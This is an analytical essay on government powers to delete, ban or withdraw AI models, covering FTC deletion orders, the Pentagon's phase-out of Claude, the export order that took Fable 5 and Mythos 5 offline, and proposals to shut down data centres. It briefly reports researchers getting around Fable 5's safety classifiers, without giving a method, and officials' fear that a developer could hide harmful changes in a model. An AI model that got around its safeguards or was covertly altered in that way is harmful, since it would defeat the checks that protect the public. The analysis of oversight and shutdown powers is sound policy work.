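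The next case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC accused WW and Kurbo of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. In March 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The order did not affect WW's much larger programme for adults, and the FTC did not identify any model that families would lose.

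The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such systems for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them. It had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, so shoppers could only gain from the deletion.

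These three cases fit the claim that authorities order deletion only where few outsiders would suffer. Two settlements with Amazon's businesses, both announced on 31 May 2023, test it better because they involved products with millions of users. Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed. The doorbells kept working. In the other settlement, over the voice assistant Alexa, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings for too long and noted that they were valuable for training Alexa. Amazon had to pay $25 million, delete some of the recordings and stop using them for training, but did not have to destroy the models behind Alexa.

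The Ring case shows that a company's size does not protect it from having to delete models if the FTC can separate the unlawful models from the product people use. Deleting Alexa's models could have disabled the assistant in millions of homes, and the FTC settled for a milder order. But the offences also differed, which could explain that even if the FTC was not worried about disrupting users. Ring's staff should never have had access to the videos, whereas the main complaint about Alexa was that Amazon had kept recordings too long.

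### Why no widely used model has been deleted

As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a widely used general-purpose model. One explanation is that too many people depend on such models. The contrast between Ring and Alexa gives this some support, as does the European opinion's emphasis on proportionality. But neither the FTC nor the Garante has publicly given it as a reason.

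The FTC's pattern could also have arisen without any concern for users. All five cases ended in settlements, and a company will readily give up a model it has stopped using but fight to keep one that earns most of its income. An agency with a limited budget would therefore win deletion mainly of models that companies no longer needed.

European authorities have rarely had to make this choice. The Garante found OpenAI's processing unlawful, but on training it found only that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began. That is a serious failing, but a legal basis could still have existed, and the European opinion accepts that a developer may sometimes rely on legitimate interest. The court in Rome then annulled the decision without ruling on any of these points.

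The Garante also said it added only a fine and a campaign in 2024 because it had already ordered corrective measures in April 2023. Italian law would have given it some basis for going further, since it bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. The authority had been willing to block the whole service in 2023, so it is less likely that concern for users kept it from ordering deletion.

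Unsettled law and narrower remedies therefore explain the European cases better than fear of disruption does, while the Alexa case could support either explanation. The Irish authority can now rule on how OpenAI trained its early models. Even if it finds a serious breach, deletion may achieve little, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT ran on in March 2023. An order would cover current models only if the authority could show that the unlawful data was in them too.

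## The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, but gave the military six months to replace it. The government was acting as a customer that objected to two limits Anthropic placed on military use, not as a safety regulator, and no authority had found that Claude was harming the public. The dispute still shows how dependence on a product affects the power to ban it, because the Pentagon relied on Claude and would have suffered much of the disruption itself.

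### The quarrel over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how their dispute with Anthropic developed. By January 2026 the company allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

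Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if the two sides could not agree.

The Pentagon maintained that mass surveillance was already illegal and that its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, offered to acknowledge those rules in writing, but Anthropic thought the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard them. The Pentagon also considered it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a private company when so many uses fall into grey areas, according to Axios'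 *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*.

Michael also feared that Anthropic might interfere in an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

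On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a supplier that might compromise the systems it provides. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

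The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for no more than six months. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. By 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, which set the deadline at the start of September.

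### Why the Pentagon needed time

Until recently, Claude had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Tiron reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Rivals could not take over at once, partly because security approval is slow; Anthropic's had taken 18 months. xAI had recently agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, but sources told Axios it was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement. Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems.

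Other suppliers had built Claude into their products. Palantir, a large defence software company, used it in its most sensitive military work and would probably have to find another model. One defence official told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass".

CBS News, citing two sources, reported that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after the ban was announced. CBS said it was unclear how the military was using it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude as turning large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence. In the same article, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not launch a weapon.

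Technicians can replace one model with another in minutes, but the replacement must first pass security reviews, and someone has to disconnect Claude from each tool that uses it. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Retraining users takes even longer. Models make different mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers to check. After a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Kahn worried that this would temporarily increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People who had adapted their work most closely to Claude would have the most to relearn.

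According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is installed on a military system. The company therefore could not have switched Claude off before the phase-out ended and left the Pentagon without it overnight, as Italian users were left without ChatGPT. Trump still threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition.

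### Who had to stop immediately

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department had already announced that it was disabling the service when it told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies may have needed Claude less than the military did, or they may have been eager to obey the president.

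Hegseth's order gave contractors no transition period. Anthropic argued in court that it was contradictory to require the company to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while barring other contractors from using Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

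Companies with several suppliers had less to fear. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model vendor, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

The phase-out therefore reduced C, the ban's cost to the public, mainly by protecting the military, which would have held officials accountable for a failure. Outside firms had to work out for themselves what the order required. The government later conceded that no statute allowed it to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

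### The rulings and the September deadline

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

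| Government action | What it required | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked since 26 March |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | No commercial activity with Anthropic | Blocked since 26 March |
| Designation under section 3252 | Exclusion from national security systems | Blocked since 26 March, set aside on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Never suspended, upheld on 25 September |

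Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued her final ruling on 27 August, six months to the day after Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. In September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the 2018 act depends on what a company does, not why, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented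 because she thought the act covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

Public reports do not show whether the Pentagon had removed Claude by the start of September, or whether it exempted any systems. Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The government had told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with the company.

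On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Unless a court reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems, while other agencies can use it. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

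### The narrower options

Before using section 3252, the defense secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth said that none was available, but Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the record.

The most obvious alternative was to end the contract and buy from someone else. The Pentagon could also have used the ordinary procedure for suspending or debarring a contractor. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* noted that the administration did not appear to be using that procedure. The government argued that its normal purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that purchasing rules already had ways to address it.

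The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, and checking every contractor would have taken time. But the Pentagon had given itself six months, and it could have examined at least the most important uses in that time. It also had less drastic powers that would have ended its own reliance on Claude, so a lack of milder options does not explain why it chose the designation.

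### What the six months achieved

In the earlier worked example, a notice period limited the disruption from a ban enough that a company had to take the threat seriously. The Pentagon's threat was credible, since Hegseth carried it out within days, but Anthropic did not give way. The company may have thought the military needed Claude too much to follow through, especially after Hegseth raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply the model. Amodei gave a different reason, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. A company that refuses on principle may accept a heavy loss even when it believes the threat.

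Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But O'Brien and Toropin reported that the dispute also brought it customers, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in early March.

The phase-out made the ban less dangerous for the military, but it also weakened the government's bargaining position. Trump wrote "We don't need it" in the same post where he demanded six months of help from Anthropic. A supplier can see from such an order how long its customer expects to need it, and can use that time to negotiate or go to court. Anthropic won its first injunction less than a month after the order.

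The government also benefited from the extra time. It had designated Anthropic without advance notice, but it sent the company its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the reply and rejected it on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit then held that any error in skipping the earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had already had a chance to object and had failed. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI had agreed to supply the military's classified networks, which gave the Pentagon a potential replacement to prepare.

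### Whether continued use undermined the claim of danger

Lin thought the government was not behaving as if it genuinely feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model that it was first releasing for defensive cybersecurity. News outlets soon reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Relations remained uneven, and in June a separate export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models temporarily.

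How much the Pentagon's continued use of Claude matters depends on the alleged danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. If he was right, relying on it in a war was a serious risk. The government stopped pressing that claim after Anthropic explained that it could not reach installed copies, and argued instead that the company might hide harmful changes in a future version. A military with that fear could reasonably keep using a version it had already tested while it prepared to stop using Claude. It could not do so forever, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as the D.C. Circuit put it.

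Continued use can be the safer choice even when a product is dangerous, as with a faulty medical device that a hospital cannot replace. Withdrawing an intelligence tool in the first week of a war might have put soldiers at risk. The six-month phase-out is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon invented the danger.

The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is stronger evidence, because the government had said that the danger lay in new versions, and no existing dependence forced the agency to adopt this one. The agency may have decided that Mythos was useful enough to justify the risk, or that testing it first would control the risk. Either judgment is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's statement to Congress that nothing less intrusive than exclusion was reasonably available.

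## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline about a day after hearing that one of them might be unsafe. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Customers got no notice, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude. Fear of side effects did not stop the government from acting in this case. The government then lifted the order in stages over the next 18 days, and some of those hurt most by the withdrawal regained access first.

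### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

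On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

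Anthropic left the models running until the Commerce Department's order arrived. It received the order at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

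### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide stop

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking connections from other countries would not have been enough. An online service can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once.

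Many requests also reach a model without anyone logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Anthropic might see only that a customer's software had sent a request, not which employee it was for. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have required business customers to check their own staff, but it could not do that on a Friday evening.

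Lutnick seems to have wanted the worldwide stop. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told him on a call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, the department used a rule about nationality to force a withdrawal that officials had requested without success, knowing that American users would lose the models too.

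The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model, so the shutdown was much narrower than closing its whole service.

### What export-control law allows

US export controls restrict goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules and normally consults the public before adding a new one.

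BIS can avoid that delay by notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement binds the company immediately, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the government using export controls against a particular frontier model.

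The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ofcom would have had to persuade a court before blocking X, whereas the Commerce Department could act as soon as Lutnick signed a letter. This difference largely explains why Ofcom's power went unused while the US order took effect within hours.

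It is disputed whether the law permits such speed. One of the order's two legal grounds lets the department set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the same statute's consultation and public notice requirements and, if not, on what basis he had skipped them (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

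Rozenshtein, a law professor writing three days after the order, thought it had a plausible legal framework but that its validity depended on what the department was controlling. He considered the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, the clearest fit for export law. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses the model online, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. It might even exclude researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

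He also thought the department could arguably control some of the model's answers, since export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. He was most doubtful about treating all remote use as an export, because the law has not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The department would therefore have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a preventive measure, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be relied on to stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were reliable enough.

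Bloomberg published the order's text the day after Rozenshtein wrote, and the text weakened the argument about answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter names the models and mentions no particular kind of output. It also argues that the company has not "released" the technology to a user who sends a question and gets a reply, because the user never sees the model's code or weights. The department might respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough replies. But the rules do not treat distributing a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

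The department's past advice also makes the order harder to justify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS advised that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The order's other legal ground concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about such users, but found no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner.

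One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company that wants the government to approve its future models has good reason not to sue, even with a strong case.

### What Anthropic refused to do

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, gave the government's account in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration had then imposed the control "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. Rozenshtein summarised the government's account as a "last resort" against a company that had put its product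 ahead of safety.

Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running after officials raised the problem, but the accounts differ on whether it had a fair chance to do anything else. If the ninety-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic had time to switch off the models but not to build and test a new safeguard, so by Friday afternoon it could only withdraw them or defy the request.

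The public evidence on how serious the weakness was favours Anthropic. The company later reported that every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic chose those tests and gave Moussouris the report, so neither source is fully independent. But Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, which the government has not published.

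The government could still have been right to worry. Fable 5 was safe for the public only if its safeguards kept users from reaching the abilities of Mythos 5. A test got past those safeguards on the third day, and although it was harmless, it might have led to a more dangerous bypass. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. A short interim order would have given the government time to investigate, but this one had no end date and also covered Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use.

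The administration had a separate concern about Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given access to a foreign organisation, which the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off access without needing the threat. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two sides discussed Fable 5.

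*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

### Who bore the cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what the withdrawal cost Anthropic's customers. The company described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model had been out for only three days, so the figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

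Few customers had probably come to depend on a model that was three days old, and most could return to Opus 4.8. The order's early timing limited the damage, as it did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. But Greenberg Traurig warned that some business software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company might have started relying on Fable 5 without choosing to.

Network defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that AI companies would try to avoid similar orders by removing abilities that defenders need. According to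 Perez, Anthropic's programme for defenders had roughly fifty member organisations from early April, with more due to join. Nobody has published figures on how many flaws went unrepaired, or how many attacks succeeded, as a result of Mythos 5 being offline.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models their company had built, and some were still shut out in late June, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The number affected is not public. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that such treatment would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs, but the policy lasted less than three weeks.

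The order treated allies the same way as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but now its foreign staff could not use the model. The British government reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

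Such reactions undermined another of the administration's policies. Since July 2025 it had been running a programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign ministry considering such a system now had to consider that it might lose access overnight. Stamos said many companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States, though he gave no numbers. Investors also had reason to worry. Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Any effect of the order on that valuation would be hard to separate from everything else happening to the company.

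### The staged reopening

Anthropic and the Commerce Department held daily talks for two weeks, and access returned step by step.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Allowed for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
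| 30 June | Export control lifted | Export control lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The 26 June list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

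The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who used it. This helped American cyber-defenders and Anthropic's foreign researchers, two of the groups that the original order had most obviously harmed. The department could have taken this intermediate step on 12 June. If it had let existing partners keep Mythos 5 while it investigated Fable 5, defenders would have lost much less.

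Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier works more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The fix therefore continues to inconvenience users slightly, though far less than losing the model.

According to Sobhan, Lutnick's final letter said he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work that had begun almost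 two years earlier. The government's original complaint was about one weakness in one model, but the final commitments also covered future models.

Anthropic also proposed scoring such weaknesses by how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The company drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to guide developers' responses, but a regulator could use a similar one to decide whether to ask for a fix, restrict a model to trusted users or withdraw it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same thing.

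Concern about side effects probably influenced how long the models stayed offline, even though it had not prevented the order. Rozenshtein had observed early on that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A Commerce Department spokesman later presented the speed of the talks as an achievement, saying the government had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI". But officials did not say that the disruption had persuaded them to reopen access. In his letters, Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation and improved safeguards.

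### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices wanted the company to start with a small set of approved partners because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

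OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not on such strict terms. It then sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

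This step was less disruptive. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, and OpenAI's older models stayed available. In the earlier formula, C was mainly a short delay in getting something new. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) complained that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber-defenders, but waiting two weeks for a model does less harm than losing it mid-task. An authority that expects to have doubts about a model can therefore spare the public a lot of disruption by raising them before the release.

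The legal position was less clear. The government issued no order, and an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June rules out mandatory licences for new models. When reports said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). Perez traces the arrangement to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. But Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Critics pointed out that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal. A formal power to delay a release for a set time could be just as mild and would give the company a formal decision to challenge.

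Officials may have used a milder step with OpenAI mainly because they reached the company before it launched GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lessons from June don't fully explain the milder step, because the executive order came ten days before the export control and already provided for companies to share new models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release.

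### Whether the order made later requests more effective

Kessler thought it had. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the matter had told Axios on the weekend of the withdrawal that companies "will not screw with the White House".

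Anthropic's behaviour fits this. The administration had already threatened it with export controls over foreign access to Mythos, but the company still kept Fable 5 running when officials asked it to stop. After the government carried out the threat, Anthropic promised to submit its most capable models for early testing. Ayres and Braithwaite expected one well-chosen case to affect other companies in the same way. OpenAI accepted tougher terms than it had expected while its main rival's best public model was offline.

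But OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government since before the order against Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials about the model in early June. The Information reported that he told staff a limited preview was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible. He may have feared an export control, or he may have expected testing to go faster if OpenAI cooperated. Anthropic had also chosen a limited release for an earlier Mythos model in April, without any order. The June order probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse, and may explain why it accepted such a short list of customers, but the company might well have agreed to some delay anyway.

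The threat may also become less effective. Companies saw the government drop the ban after 18 days, and legal scholars have since made strong arguments against it. A company with less to lose than Anthropic might go to court. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut global safety and governance. Unpredictability can make a cautious company more obedient, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. American export controls have much less power over models that foreign companies build and run abroad.

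## Proposals to shut down data centres and AI models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline because Anthropic obeyed the June order. If a company refused such an order, or had lost control of its system, a government might have to shut down the computers running it. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed emergency powers to shut down AI. The British proposals would let a minister close a data centre or stop only the AI system running there. Closing the data centre could also cut off people using other services that run there.

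### The building and the model

Many data centres serve unrelated customers. Some owners rent out only space, electricity and cooling, and may not know what their tenants' computers are doing. Others, such as Amazon's cloud business, rent out computing power and can move a customer's work between buildings. Some data centres specialise in developing and running AI, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel told a House of Commons debate on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

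Suppose a dangerous model runs in five shared data centres, each with 199 other customers. Closing one centre cuts off those 199 customers but removes only a fifth of the model's capacity, and the developer's software may send users' requests to the other four. Closing all five stops the model but cuts off 995 other customers. If the developer withdraws the model instead, only the model's users lose a service.

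Shutting down a model can be more disruptive than closing a data centre. A popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, while a data centre built for AI may be training a model that has not yet been released to the public. Closing that data centre would cost the developer a great deal but would not take away any service the public already uses.

| What the government stops | Who loses a service | Who has to act | How the danger could continue |
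|---|---|---|---|
| A shared data centre | Every customer in the building and everyone who depends on them | The building's operator | The model runs in another building |
| A data centre used only for AI | The developer and users of any models that run there | The building's operator | The developer has a copy elsewhere |
| One model | All of its users, wherever it runs | The developer, or whoever runs the copy | Someone has already downloaded or stolen it |
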